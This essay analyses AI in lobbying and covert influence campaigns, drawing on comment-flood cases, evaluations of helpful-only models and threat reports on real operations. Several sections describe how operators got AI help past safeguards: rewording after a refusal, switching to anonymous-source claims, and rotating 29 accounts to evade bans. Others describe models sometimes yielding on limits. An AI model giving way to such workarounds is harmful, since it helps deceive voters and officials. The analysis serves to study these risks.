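A second reason to be careful about applying these results to officials is that a large average shift in opinion may not change any votes. Suppose each of the twelve members of a board rates a proposed rule from 0 to 100 and votes for it if the rating is above 50. Seven members are at 20 and five are at 80, so the rule fails. An argument that moves everyone up by 10 points leaves the vote at seven to five against. If two of the seven had started at 45, the same argument would have reversed the result. Among thousands of voters, some will be close to 50, but on a board there may be nobody, particularly on an issue where members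 have party ties or have already taken a public position.

To measure whether letters changed legislators' positions, Kreps and Kriner would have needed letters about particular bills and a record of how the recipients then voted. That is harder than counting replies because bills differ from state to state.

Officials can also respond to what they think the public wants, even if nobody has changed their minds about the issue itself. A campaign can therefore influence them just by making it look as if many people agree with it, without being persuasive in the way that Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

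### The South Coast comments

The best-documented attempt of this kind involved the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025, its board considered two rules that would have set sales targets for electric furnaces and water heaters and added fees to gas ones, starting at $100 for a furnace and $50 for a water heater. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma. The board rejected them seven to five.

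Before the vote, the district had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026), public records showed that the comments came through CiviClick, a company in Washington that calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform." Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign but did not answer questions about who had paid for it. He is also a partner at a large lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of the Southern California Gas Company.

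The claim that people had not agreed to send these comments is often stated more firmly than the evidence allows. The district's cybersecurity team contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a comment, and three said they knew nothing about it. Three denials are serious, but five replies are too few to show how common this was among the other 20,000 comments. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share of people who had not sent their comments could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The district said it had too few responses to reach a definite conclusion. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, suggested that the three might have forgotten.

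The second is that AI wrote the comments. CiviClick sells an AI tool for writing individual letters, which are harder to recognise as a campaign than thousands of copies of one text. But after the story appeared, Clevinger told the Los Angeles Times that the company had not used AI to write the letters in this campaign, although it had in others. He would not explain how the comments were produced, citing confidentiality agreements. Government Technology republished an earlier version of the story, from before this denial, as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a stronger headline than the reporting supports. In June 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still described the comments as apparently AI-generated and did not mention the denial.

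The campaign Clevinger describes could have been run without AI. He told a trade publication that the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database, which would mean that about 4 percent of them sent a comment. He called the work gruelling and said it had taken meticulous planning. If his account is accurate, people did the planning that Sanders and Schneier expected a machine to do, and the software only made a large mailing easier.

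### Whether the comments changed the vote

Insiders at the district told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. Their main evidence was the volume, since an agenda item normally attracts fewer than half a dozen comments. Wilkins's *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative* quotes a sponsored interview in which Klink went further, saying that CiviClick had made "the ultimate difference". As a consultant, Klink had an obvious reason to say this in an interview that served as an advertisement. But in his statement to the newspaper, he described the emails as one part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had opposed the rules.

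Board members had other reasons to vote no. In the weeks before the vote, the region's federal prosecutor, a Trump appointee, had warned them that he would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. A federal appeals court had already struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. About 250 people took part in the board's meeting, many of them worried about costs. One board member who voted against the rules gave the price of appliances as her reason.

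Two members would have had to change sides to reverse the result. The emails could have changed two votes, perhaps by making opposition to the rules look safer, but the public record doesn't identify any member who would have voted differently without them. Cause and effect is again hard to establish, especially here, because no similar board faced the same rules and received no emails.

The district's check of the comments was very small, and outside groups asked for a fuller investigation. In February, CleanTechnica's *Advocates call on California attorney general, LA district attorney to investigate* (2026) reported demands for an inquiry into who had funded the campaign and whether it had broken the law. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), was still calling for one in April. It correctly says that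 a majority of those who replied to the district denied sending comments, but that majority was only three people.

### Eighty-five letters in the Bay Area

A similar case in northern California suggests a campaign may not need thousands of messages. The Bay Area Air District was considering a rule that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that a software company sent the district at least 85 letters on behalf of the Bay Area Council, a business group. The letters cited the cost to homeowners and asked for more economic analysis. In spring 2026, the district's staff recommended a one-year delay.

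The evidence that people had not written the letters is better in this case. The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026) says that ten people contacted by the San Francisco Chronicle denied writing the letters sent in their names. That is about 12 percent of the 85 letters, and others might also have denied writing theirs. The business group denied that AI had been used, although the software company, Speak4, advertises AI-written letters. Chevron, a member of the Council, gave it about $150,000 in the quarter when the Council campaigned against the rule. The Council did not say what the money was for.

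The delay followed the letters, but showing that the letters caused it is no easier here than in the South Coast case. Asking for more analysis may have been more effective than asking for rejection, because staff can agree to more analysis without giving up the rule. If so, the useful decision was what to ask for, and there is no evidence that a model made that decision.

The two cases led California to change its law. Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 1159 on 30 September 2026. The law bars anyone from knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a real person has contacted a government agency, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). If CiviClick's account is right, the ban would not have covered the South Coast comments, even those whose supposed senders did not know about them.

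## Whole influence campaigns: tests and known cases

According to CiviClick's chief executive, people planned the South Coast campaign. Anthropic has since tested whether models can plan and run an influence operation from start to finish without human prompting. An influence operation is a campaign that hides who is behind it, for example through fake social-media accounts. *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports that in this test, the company's first of its kind, its latest models refused nearly every task with their normal safeguards in place. Without those safeguards, only Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks, and Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction.

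### A simulated platform and 140 criteria

Anthropic describes the design in its Mythos Preview system card, the technical report published with the model. The model worked on simulated social media, where it faced moderation and opponents. In one scenario, a hypothetical user told it to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting. In the other, the user told it to inflame social and political divisions in a country. Anthropic tested "helpful-only" versions of its models, which had received less training to refuse harmful requests, so that the scores would measure ability rather than willingness.

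| Helpful-only model | Criteria met, discouraging voters | Criteria met, inflaming divisions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% | 38% |

Each scenario had 70 success criteria, and Mythos Preview met about 71 of the 140 on average. "More than half the tasks" therefore seems to mean more than half of the criteria across both scenarios, not that half of the campaigns succeeded. Mythos Preview met well under half of the criteria in the second scenario. Opus 4.6 met more than half in the first scenario, although it isn't one of the two models that Anthropic says completed more than half the tasks.

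Such an average can also hide failures at essential steps, as it did with the travel itineraries that followed most of the rules but rarely all of them. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview could not effectively manage fake personas and networks of accounts, coordinate the delivery of content, or deceive people individually on a large scale. Without those abilities, a model can do little more for a covert campaign than supply text. Outside evaluators, whom Anthropic does not name in that part of the card, reached results consistent with its assessment.

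The hypothetical user chose the goal, and the model did the planning and acting. The targets were voters and the general public. The scores measure how much of the campaign the model carried out, so they don't show how many real people would have stayed home on election day.

### A longer campaign with changing orders

Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 for the same ability in June 2026 and made the test harder for Claude Opus 5 in July. The Opus 5 system card describes the new version. The campaign now lasts several simulated weeks, and the platform bans accounts and limits how often they can post. The model can read replies to its posts. In some runs the operator changes the campaign's objective partway through, so the model has to revise its plan as well as carry it out.

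Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three levels of difficulty and reported the median score, out of 32 points, at the highest level:

| Helpful-only model | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Opus 5 earned 73 percent of the points in the first scenario and 81 percent in the second. These scores can't be compared with Mythos Preview's much lower ones, because Anthropic changed both the environment and the scoring. Opus 5 was half a point behind Mythos 5 in one scenario and two and a half points ahead in the other, but with eight runs each, gaps that small could easily be luck.

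Anthropic's assessment changed only slightly. It had written that Mythos Preview needed substantial human direction for "most operational steps", and that Opus 5 would need it for "many operational steps" of a real campaign. A model can evidently earn four fifths of the points without Anthropic concluding that it could run a real operation alone. Anthropic gives no score for an experienced human team, which would be a helpful comparison. Other researchers would struggle to repeat the test because developers don't normally release helpful-only versions of their models.

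### Ten operators and a hashtag

Researchers at the University of Southern California ran a simpler simulation for *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025). According to The Washington Times (2026), they put 50 agents on an imitation of the social network X. Ten were operators instructed to promote a fictional candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with political leanings based on data from the 2020 American election. The agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

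The researchers tried three arrangements. In the first, the operators knew only the goal; in the second, they also knew which accounts were their teammates; and in the third, they held regular strategy sessions and voted on a shared plan. Operators who knew their teammates began to repost one another's messages and settled on the same talking points, although nobody had told them to. People had set the goal and chosen the team, but the agents then did all the writing and reposting without further direction.

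Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, said that automated campaigns of this kind were "already technically possible". That is a fair description of the posting, but the strategy sessions made little difference. Operators who only knew who their teammates were coordinated about as well as operators who had agreed on a plan. One operator's stated reason for reposting a message was that "it has already gained engagement from several teammates". A fixed rule to repost whatever teammates post would have had much the same effect. Spreading a hashtag requires very little planning because the order of the steps hardly matters, whereas a lobbyist who files an amendment after the meeting is too late.

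The operators arrived at five strategies that resemble those of real influence operations, such as keeping a consistent message and promoting content that was already doing well. Marketing guides contain the same advice, so the model could have reproduced it from its training text.

The ordinary users in the simulation were also Llama agents, so the messages that spread were those that Llama agents were inclined to repost. The researchers measured coordination and spread within this small network, so the experiment can't show whether a person would have noticed the hashtag or changed their vote.

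### The plan that ChatGPT refused

Real operations are harder to observe, and most of what is publicly known about how they use language models comes from the companies that sell the models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 the user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, who had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The user supplied six elements for the plan, including criticism of her position on immigration and anger about American tariffs, but ChatGPT refused to help.

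At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report that was clearly about the same operation. The report covered five of the six themes. OpenAI concluded that the operation had apparently gone ahead without its model, and it found posts on several platforms that matched the description.

People therefore worked out most of the plan before approaching ChatGPT, and people carried it out. OpenAI found very little effect. The videos it identified on YouTube had fewer than ten views each, the posts on X typically had no engagement, and the operation's most successful image on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. OpenAI accepts that it probably didn't find everything, but nothing it found suggests the operation damaged Takaichi.

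The audience was mainly the Japanese public, but the draft plan also proposed sending Japanese politicians complaints from people posing as foreign residents. OpenAI does not report whether anyone sent the complaints.

The same user's reports described a much larger effort, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. In one update, the user's unit claimed to have made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than 0.3 percent, had received more than 300 shares or comments. If these figures are accurate, the unit had no shortage of text or labour, and a model that wrote more posts would not have solved the problem of low engagement.

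OpenAI also banned users linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on Telegram. One of them asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for an election-interference team, apparently in Africa, and to translate a list of services for clients. Other prompts contained rough options for a campaign in Madagascar. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched these proposals, so there are no results to judge them by.

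A smaller episode from the Rybar case is more informative. The user generated seven posts with a single prompt, and OpenAI later found six of them on X, each from a different account. The most viewed post had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Because the same model wrote all the posts from one prompt, OpenAI reasonably attributes the difference in views mostly to the accounts.

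### Nine operations that used Claude

Anthropic's first threat report, from March 2025, described a commercial network in which Claude decided when and how accounts should engage. These were small decisions within a campaign whose purpose someone else had set. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers nine later operations. Anthropic rated the reach of most of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to 6. A rating of 4 means the content reached mainstream media.

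| Operation, as Anthropic attributes it | What people supplied | What Claude did | Audience | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian operator in the Central African Republic | topics and talking points | wrote radio scripts, posts and staff contracts | the country's public | 4 |
| French advertising firm | political slants for each audience | wrote articles for about 70 fake news sites | readers on six continents | 2 |
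| Turkish technology company | voter data and targets | built tools to target voters and run about 1,000 fake accounts | Malaysian voters | 2 |
| Editors working for Russian state media | source material and framing | wrote and edited news | mainly Moldova, Latin America and Africa | not rated |
| Three Iranian state institutions | state doctrine | wrote campaign plans, manuals and content | the public in Iran and abroad | 3 |
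| One operator in Bangladesh | topics and software | wrote fabricated news in batches | rural party supporters | 3 |
| Network linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | doctrine and editorial review | wrote posts and impersonated a real activist | Iranians | 2 |
| One operator in Kenya | all the main messages | wrote posts in batches of 50 | the Kenyan public | 1 |
| Operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | the mission, in a standing file | wrote briefings, profiles and testimony | the public, UN bodies and European lawmakers | 3 |

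In most of these cases, people decided on the strategy first and then used Claude to produce material quickly. Anthropic found that the Kenyan operator had chosen the core messages before using Claude, and that the operator in the Central African Republic had done most of the planning offline.

The Iranian case comes closest to a model planning a real campaign. The operators had Claude write campaign plans, operating manuals and a nine-part portfolio of international influence work. Anthropic says this would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. Claude saved them labour, but Anthropic does not say how good the plans were or how closely anyone followed them. Anthropic saw the operation's content on several platforms, but that content could have spread just as well under a mediocre plan.

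Two other operations needed little supervision once they were running. The Bangladeshi operator's software requested fabricated stories from Claude in fixed batches, and a second program scheduled the finished videos well in advance. In the case linked to the Iranian opposition, an agent with its own long-term memory could produce content without a person directing each session, although a committee still approved the work. Requesting the same 15 headlines repeatedly doesn't require planning. Both systems automated production, but there is no sign in Anthropic's account that either one chose the campaign's goals or changed its strategy when something failed.

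Most of the content Anthropic found attracted little or no genuine engagement. The French firm's sites published at least 8,913 articles, which drew little visible response. The widest reach came through broadcasters that already had audiences, including a radio station in the Central African Republic. The Breakout Scale measures only how far content travelled. Finding out whether anyone believed it requires persuasion experiments.

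These low ratings are weaker evidence than they look. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, stopped several before they could build an audience, and can't directly see what happens to content once it leaves Claude. Neither company's records would include an operation that used a model installed on its operators' own computers. The cases show that these operations mostly failed to reach people, but not how often undetected ones succeed.

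### What refusals prevent

In Anthropic's tests, the fully trained version of Mythos Preview almost always refused, scoring near 0 percent on the two scenarios, and the fully trained Opus 5 also refused to take part. But the user in those scenarios openly asks for something that Anthropic's rules forbid, and real operators are often less direct. In the Malaysian case, Claude recognised one document as political defamation and refused to continue. The operator then negotiated milder wording and kept building the same system. In the Central African Republic, Claude refused a request to name real people as militants, which was meant to provoke action by the security forces, so the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources.

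Anthropic's tests of longer conversations are closer to this situation. In the April update, simulated users worked towards an influence operation step by step, and Opus 4.7 responded appropriately in 94 percent of the conversations. At that rate, ten independent attempts would include at least one failure 46 percent of the time (1 − 0.94¹⁰). Real attempts are less independent, and each one gives Anthropic's monitoring another chance to detect the user. Even so, a high rate of refusal in single conversations doesn't guarantee much against a persistent operator.

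Later tests are stricter. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on 16 scenarios, with ten conversations each. Some harmful requests looked like ordinary work, such as debugging code or editing text, and partial help counted as a failure. Reviewers found that the model helped with the legitimate messages for a social-media campaign but declined to produce the posting schedule and account histories that would have made the accounts look independent. They also found that it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes gave way on a limit it had set.

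Even a firm refusal removes only one model's help. The Takaichi operation seems to have lost little when ChatGPT declined to help, since its staff already had a plan and could write their own posts. The same user claimed that teams in their province had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can run on their own hardware, though OpenAI could not confirm this. Bans are somewhat inconvenient, but the Bangladeshi operator got around them by rotating through 29 Claude accounts.

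The safeguards may be more valuable as a source of information. OpenAI learned about the operation against Takaichi because someone asked for help polishing a status report. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI passed on a tip about repeated misuse of its own service. A company that sees an operation while people are still building it can warn the platforms before many posts appear.

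None of this would or should stop an ordinary lobbyist. Anthropic's rules forbid deceptive campaigns but allow people to ask for campaign material. Half of the 600 election prompts in its April test were legitimate requests that the models were meant to fulfil. A trade association that openly asked for a plan to get its amendment before a committee would have no reason to expect a refusal. The near-zero scores therefore don't measure how much help models give to open campaigns.

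### Campaigns aimed at policymakers

Of the known cases, the one linked to the United Arab Emirates came closest to a campaign aimed at policymakers. Its operator was working against the Muslim Brotherhood and against UN officials who had criticised the Emirates' conduct in Sudan. The operator used Claude to compile profiles of 18 members of the European Parliament and several journalists. Claude also wrote testimony for two people to deliver at a session of the UN Human Rights Council, with restrictions to keep any mention of the Emirates out of both speeches.

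A person had set the mission in advance, in a file that the system reused across hundreds of sessions, and Claude then produced the documents. Anthropic's account of what happened to them is inconsistent. In its summary of trends, it writes that someone delivered the testimony in a live session of the Council, but in the case study it says it cannot confirm that any of the testimony or profiles reached their intended audiences. The more cautious version is safer to rely on. Anthropic found no confirmed effect on policy, and it does not report that the operator contacted any European lawmaker or that any lawmaker changed position.

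Anthropic's test and the Southern California simulation both concern campaigns aimed at voters and the general public, not policymakers, and mostly require skills that a lobbyist doesn't need. Success or failure at running fake accounts doesn't establish whether a model could work out which committee member to approach first or write a usable plan for a trade association.

A comparable test for lobbying would be harder to build. Anthropic could base its simulated moderation on real platforms, whose account bans and posting limits are observable, but private talks between lobbyists and legislators leave no similar record for simulating a committee chair.

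## Access, money, feedback and disclosure rules

A lobbyist needs access to get a private meeting with a committee chair. In *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, Sanders and Schneier left this to people because they thought AI could supply neither access nor money. How much that limits automated lobbying depends on what clients pay lobbyists for. A model could do much of the work if clients mainly want someone who understands bills and procedure, but not if they want someone the chair already knows.

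### What clients pay for

A lobbyist's policy knowledge is hard to separate from their personal connections, because someone who has spent ten years on a senator's staff usually has both. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010) separates them by studying lobbyists who used to work for members of Congress and whose former bosses then left office. When a senator retires, a former staffer who now lobbies loses that connection in Congress but knows as much about health policy as before.

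The researchers used American lobbying firms' reports from 1998 to 2008. When a senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for that senator fell by 24 percent on average, or about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. The drop came within six months, and revenue did not recover. Lobbyists lost the most when the departing politician had served on one of the committees that control taxes and spending. For former House staff as a whole, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

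This is strong evidence that clients pay for connections, but about three quarters of the revenue remained after the senator left. Some of that probably came from other contacts, since the study covered only ties to former employers, and some from experience and expertise that a model might partly replace.

*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) directly compared connections with expertise, using records of about 37,000 federal lobbyists. It counted lobbyists as connected to the politicians they donated to, and as experts if they worked on a narrow range of issues. Both measures are crude, because lobbyists can donate to a politician they barely know, or work on one issue for years without learning much about it. When a legislator moved from a health committee to a defence committee, lobbyists connected to that legislator tended to move to defence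 issues as well. This would be odd for a health specialist but makes sense for someone whose main asset is a connection to the legislator.

Expertise also mattered. Politicians mostly dealt with lobbyists from their own side, but they were more likely to deal with one from the other side if that lobbyist was an expert. Experts and connected lobbyists both earned more than others, though the premium for connections was more consistent. When an issue became prominent in Congress, specialists in it did not earn more, because other lobbyists started working on it too. Expertise was therefore fairly easy to replace even before language models, which should make it cheaper still.

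Clients were still paying for connections in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* (2026) reports that Ballard Partners, a firm with ties to the Trump administration, earned more than $88 million that year, over four times as much as in 2024. One firm's success proves little, but growth that large is hard to attribute to better summaries of bills.

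### Whether contributions buy meetings

The best evidence on money and access comes from an experiment in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016). In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal American campaign group, wanted members of the House of Representatives to cosponsor a bill to ban a chemical. It emailed 191 offices, all of one party, and asked each to meet about a dozen local CREDO members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. It described them as "local campaign donors" to a randomly chosen third of the offices and as "local constituents" to the rest.

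| Most senior person at the meeting | Emails that said "constituents" (127 offices) | Emails that said "donors" (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone from the office | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The word "donors" had little effect on whether the group got a meeting, but it made senior people much more likely to attend. The size of the effect is uncertain because the second row compares eight meetings with three, but a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The emails did not say that anyone had donated to the member they were sent to, so someone who had given that member a lot of money would presumably do better. But the experiment involved only one group and one party, and Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that some offices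 may have taken the word as a sign that the group cared more about the bill.

Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, sent public-records requests to towns and cities in five states and found no evidence that donors got better access. The two results are compatible, because officials are legally required to answer a records request but don't have to grant a meeting.

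A model could easily write CREDO's emails and send many more of them. At the rates in the experiment, a group of ordinary constituents would need about 42 requests to get one meeting with a member or chief of staff, while a group of donors would need eight. Software makes 42 requests easy to send, which helps a group looking for cosponsors among hundreds of members much more than it helps a trade association that needs one particular committee chair.

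*Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices* describes legislators as giving access disproportionately to people who can offer electoral support or useful information about policy, so money isn't the only way to get a meeting. A model could help a small association show how an amendment would affect employers in the chair's district, and the association may get a hearing for that reason. Sanders and Schneier were therefore probably a little too quick to treat access as something AI can't help with.

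### Learning from a bill

CREDO's campaign also shows how little lobbyists can learn from results. Kalla and Broockman had assigned the emails at random and knew who had attended each meeting. But only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study. The rate was the same in both groups, and several cosponsors' offices had never answered the emails. Congress never voted on the bill. The researchers therefore learned how to get better meetings, but not whether the meetings had any effect.

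Lobbyists learn even less from an ordinary campaign. A bill may take years, several groups may lobby for it at once, and if it passes, all of them can claim credit with their clients. Suppose bills of a certain kind pass 10 percent of the time, and an extra round of meetings raises this to 15 percent. A firm would need about 1,370 bills, with the extra meetings held for a random half, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. At 20 bills a year, this would take nearly 70 years. A coding agent that runs a test every 30 seconds would get 1,370 results in about half a day.

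Firms don't choose at random where to put their effort, either. Suppose a firm arranges extra meetings for 40 bills that are in trouble, raising their chance of passing from 10 to 20 percent. It arranges none for another 40 bills that are fairly safe and pass 60 percent of the time. The firm's records will show that bills with extra meetings passed a third as often as those without. A model trained on these records might recommend cancelling the meetings, even though they doubled the weaker bills' chances. The opposite error arises when donors give to senators who already agree with them, and real records could contain both.

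A model could learn faster from earlier signs of progress, such as whether an office replies, who attends the meeting, or whether a sponsor adopts the suggested wording. But a model rewarded for getting meetings would learn to get them, and CREDO's results don't establish that meetings lead to support.

Human lobbyists have the same difficulty. In a survey of 181 professionals for FiscalNote's *The 2026 State of Government Affairs Report* (2026), 45 percent said they struggled to show the value of their team's work, up from 32 percent a year earlier. But lobbyists also learn from more than the final vote. Rob LeForte, who runs a Canadian lobbying firm, told Cnockaert (*AI in lobbying*, 2026) that much of what matters about legislators and their staff never appears online, and that lobbyists learn it over coffee or at receptions. A model could use such observations only if someone wrote them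 down.

### How lobbyists use AI now

FiscalNote's survey suggests that AI has become a routine tool for reading and thinking about legislation:

| Use of AI among respondents | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 29% | 57% |
| Analysing or summarising bills | 30% | 54% |
| Understanding the effect of new laws | 18% | 33% |

FiscalNote sells software for this work and says the respondents are not meant to represent the whole profession, so the exact figures should be read with some caution. The increase is probably real, though. The American Association of Political Consultants' *2026 Member Survey* (2026) found a similar one in a related trade, with 57 percent of members using AI for work every day, up from 34 percent in 2025.

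Lobbyists disagree about whether AI does strategy. Christian von Donat, a vice-president at a Canadian firm, told Cnockaert that the industry comes down to strategy and relationships and that he didn't see AI replacing either in the near future. He also said he hadn't used ChatGPT, so his view is better evidence of what clients want than of what current models can do. Muhammad Ali, of another Canadian firm, uses AI mostly for research, such as summarising what a politician has said about an issue over time. He thinks AI may suggest an effective argument but that a lobbyist still has to tailor it to the listener.

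Trade bodies have begun to recommend more ambitious uses. The training slides in *Delivering & measuring value with AI* (Public Affairs Council, 2026) suggest giving a model a policymaker's speeches and CV and having it play that person in a practice meeting. They also suggest asking a model for scenarios, for questions that expose blind spots in a strategy, and for an action plan based on the team's discussion. *The Future of Government Relations in an AI-Driven World* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) states that chambers and associations already use AI to create outreach strategies and guide strategic planning, but it is an article promoting a training programme, not a survey.

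Some firms now sell a version of the practice meeting. FTP (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, announced "synthetic audiences" in July 2026 that would let clients test messages and campaign strategies before using them. The announcement does not compare the synthetic audiences' responses with those of real audiences. A rehearsal can still be useful if it turns up an awkward question the lobbyist had not prepared for.

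Most of this is help with strategy, because a person still chooses the goal and decides which suggestions to follow. The surveys don't measure how often lobbyists adopt a model's plan mostly unchanged, and lobbyists who sell strategic advice have a reason to deny it.

### Who gains

Chris Moffatt Armes, the founder of a Canadian platform for tracking legislation, told Cnockaert that AI would help small firms, charities and people working alone do work that used to need a larger team. He sells such a tool, but lobbyists who don't have made the same argument. In September 2023, Paul Miller, who ran a small lobbying firm, told Ackley in *Lobbyists Flirt with AI While Remaining Cautious of its Promises* that faster analysis of bills might help his firm compete with larger ones. Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* describes state lawmakers and lobbyists using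 AI transcripts of hearings to follow hundreds of bills in several states. A charity that can do this may notice a harmful amendment it would previously have missed.

Sanders and Schneier expected the opposite, that AI would mostly add to the advantages of people who already had money and influence. The disagreement is partly about how to measure a gain. Suppose a group's chance of success is the quality of its preparation multiplied by its access, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The numbers below are invented, and the model ignores the possibility that the groups oppose each other:

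| | Access | Preparation before AI | Preparation with AI | Chance before | Chance with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3% | 8% |
| Large group | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 35% | 40% |

Both groups' chances have risen by five percentage points, so the gap between them is unchanged, even though the small group's chance has more than doubled and the large group's has risen by a seventh. If the large group can also afford better tools and reaches 0.9, its chance becomes 45 percent and the gap grows.

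The small group may also lose some of its access. Officials' time is limited, and if cheap software leads to far more meeting requests, offices will have to turn more of them down. They might then give more preference to names they recognise or to requests that mention donors, which would favour established lobbyists. There is no direct evidence of this yet.

Small groups probably have the best prospects in legislatures with few staff. Sanders and Schneier cite research on American state legislatures that found those with fewer resources borrowed the most text from other states and from lobbyists' model bills. A part-time legislator needs outside help with drafting more than a senator with a large staff does, and may welcome a well-drafted bill from a stranger. But large companies can send drafts to the same legislators. On balance, AI seems likely to bring more groups into lobbying and help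 them defend themselves, but not to reduce the advantage of those with access by much.

### What has to be disclosed

The main federal law is the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. As Bertrand and colleagues summarise it, a person must register if they are paid to lobby, spend more than 20 percent of their work time on lobbying activities, and make more than one lobbying contact with a politician in a quarter. Lobbying activities include background work intended for use in such contacts. Lobbying firms file a report for each client that lists the income from that client, the issues, the parts of government they contacted and the names of the lobbyists.

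This test applies to people, so a program that drafts a letter or a strategy doesn't have to register, and using one doesn't by itself oblige anyone else to. Using one could even remove a person's duty to register. Suppose an association's employee works 480 hours in a quarter and spends 20 of them in contact with legislators and 100 on research for those contacts. Lobbying takes up 25 percent of her time, so she has to register. If software reduces the research to 40 hours and she spends the other 60 on other duties, the share falls to 12.5 percent and she no longer has to register, even though she has met the same legislators and made the same requests.

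If the association still files reports because of other employees, its total lobbying expenses should include its payments for the software, but that total would not show what the software did.

People can already do a lot of influential work without registering as lobbyists. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media ‘Unlobbyists’ Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* lists strategic advice to clients, paid grassroots campaigns, public relations and polling among the activities that are largely exempt, and notes that Congress has shown little interest in changing the law. d’Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2020), in *Shadow Lobbyists*, studied former congressional officials who joined lobbying firms in potentially relevant jobs but did not register. The firms' lobbying revenue rose by 10 to 20 percent when they arrived. This suggests that the register leaves out people whose work clients value, though it doesn't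 prove that any of them lobbied illegally.

Other rules cover deception more than lobbying. California's new law on AI and public comments prohibits impersonating real people, but a company can still use a model to write a letter that it sends under its own name. Canada's lobbying commissioner, Nancy Bélanger, told Cnockaert that lobbyists who use AI must still act in good faith and take reasonable steps not to mislead anyone with the data they share. She also warned that AI tools often confuse Canada's federal lobbying rules with those of other jurisdictions, so they are unreliable for checking whether a lobbyist has to register.

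The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, applies to model developers that choose to sign it. For the most capable models, it lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess. The definition covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, and it mentions high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations. The code comes closer to covering lobbying than most AI rules do, but its duties fall on the developer. A trade association that used a model to make an honest case to a minister would probably not fall under the definition, and the code would not require it to disclose anything.

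### Three proposals from 2023

Sanders and Schneier proposed narrower bills, more time before votes and fuller disclosure. The Washington Times (2023) reported that they thought Congress was vulnerable to AI-written microlegislation because it often passes very large bills that members feel they cannot reject.

An unrelated favour would be harder to hide in a bill on a single subject. But legislators combine subjects partly because members who dislike one section will accept it in return for another, and some compromises would fail if each section needed its own vote. Splitting bills by subject would also give small groups more bills to follow. And a narrow bill can still serve a hidden interest. The Massachusetts bill on schoolchildren's data, Sanders and Schneier's own example, dealt with one subject, and they say it served Microsoft.

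More time before a vote would give legislators, journalists and rival groups a better chance to find a harmful change in a bill. Governments sometimes have to act quickly, but an exception for emergencies could allow for that if legislators didn't overuse it. A delay also gives lobbyists more time to propose changes, so it would work best if nobody could alter the text during the waiting period. AI strengthens the case for a short delay, because a model can compare two versions of a long bill in minutes and a person can spend the remaining time on the changes that look suspicious.

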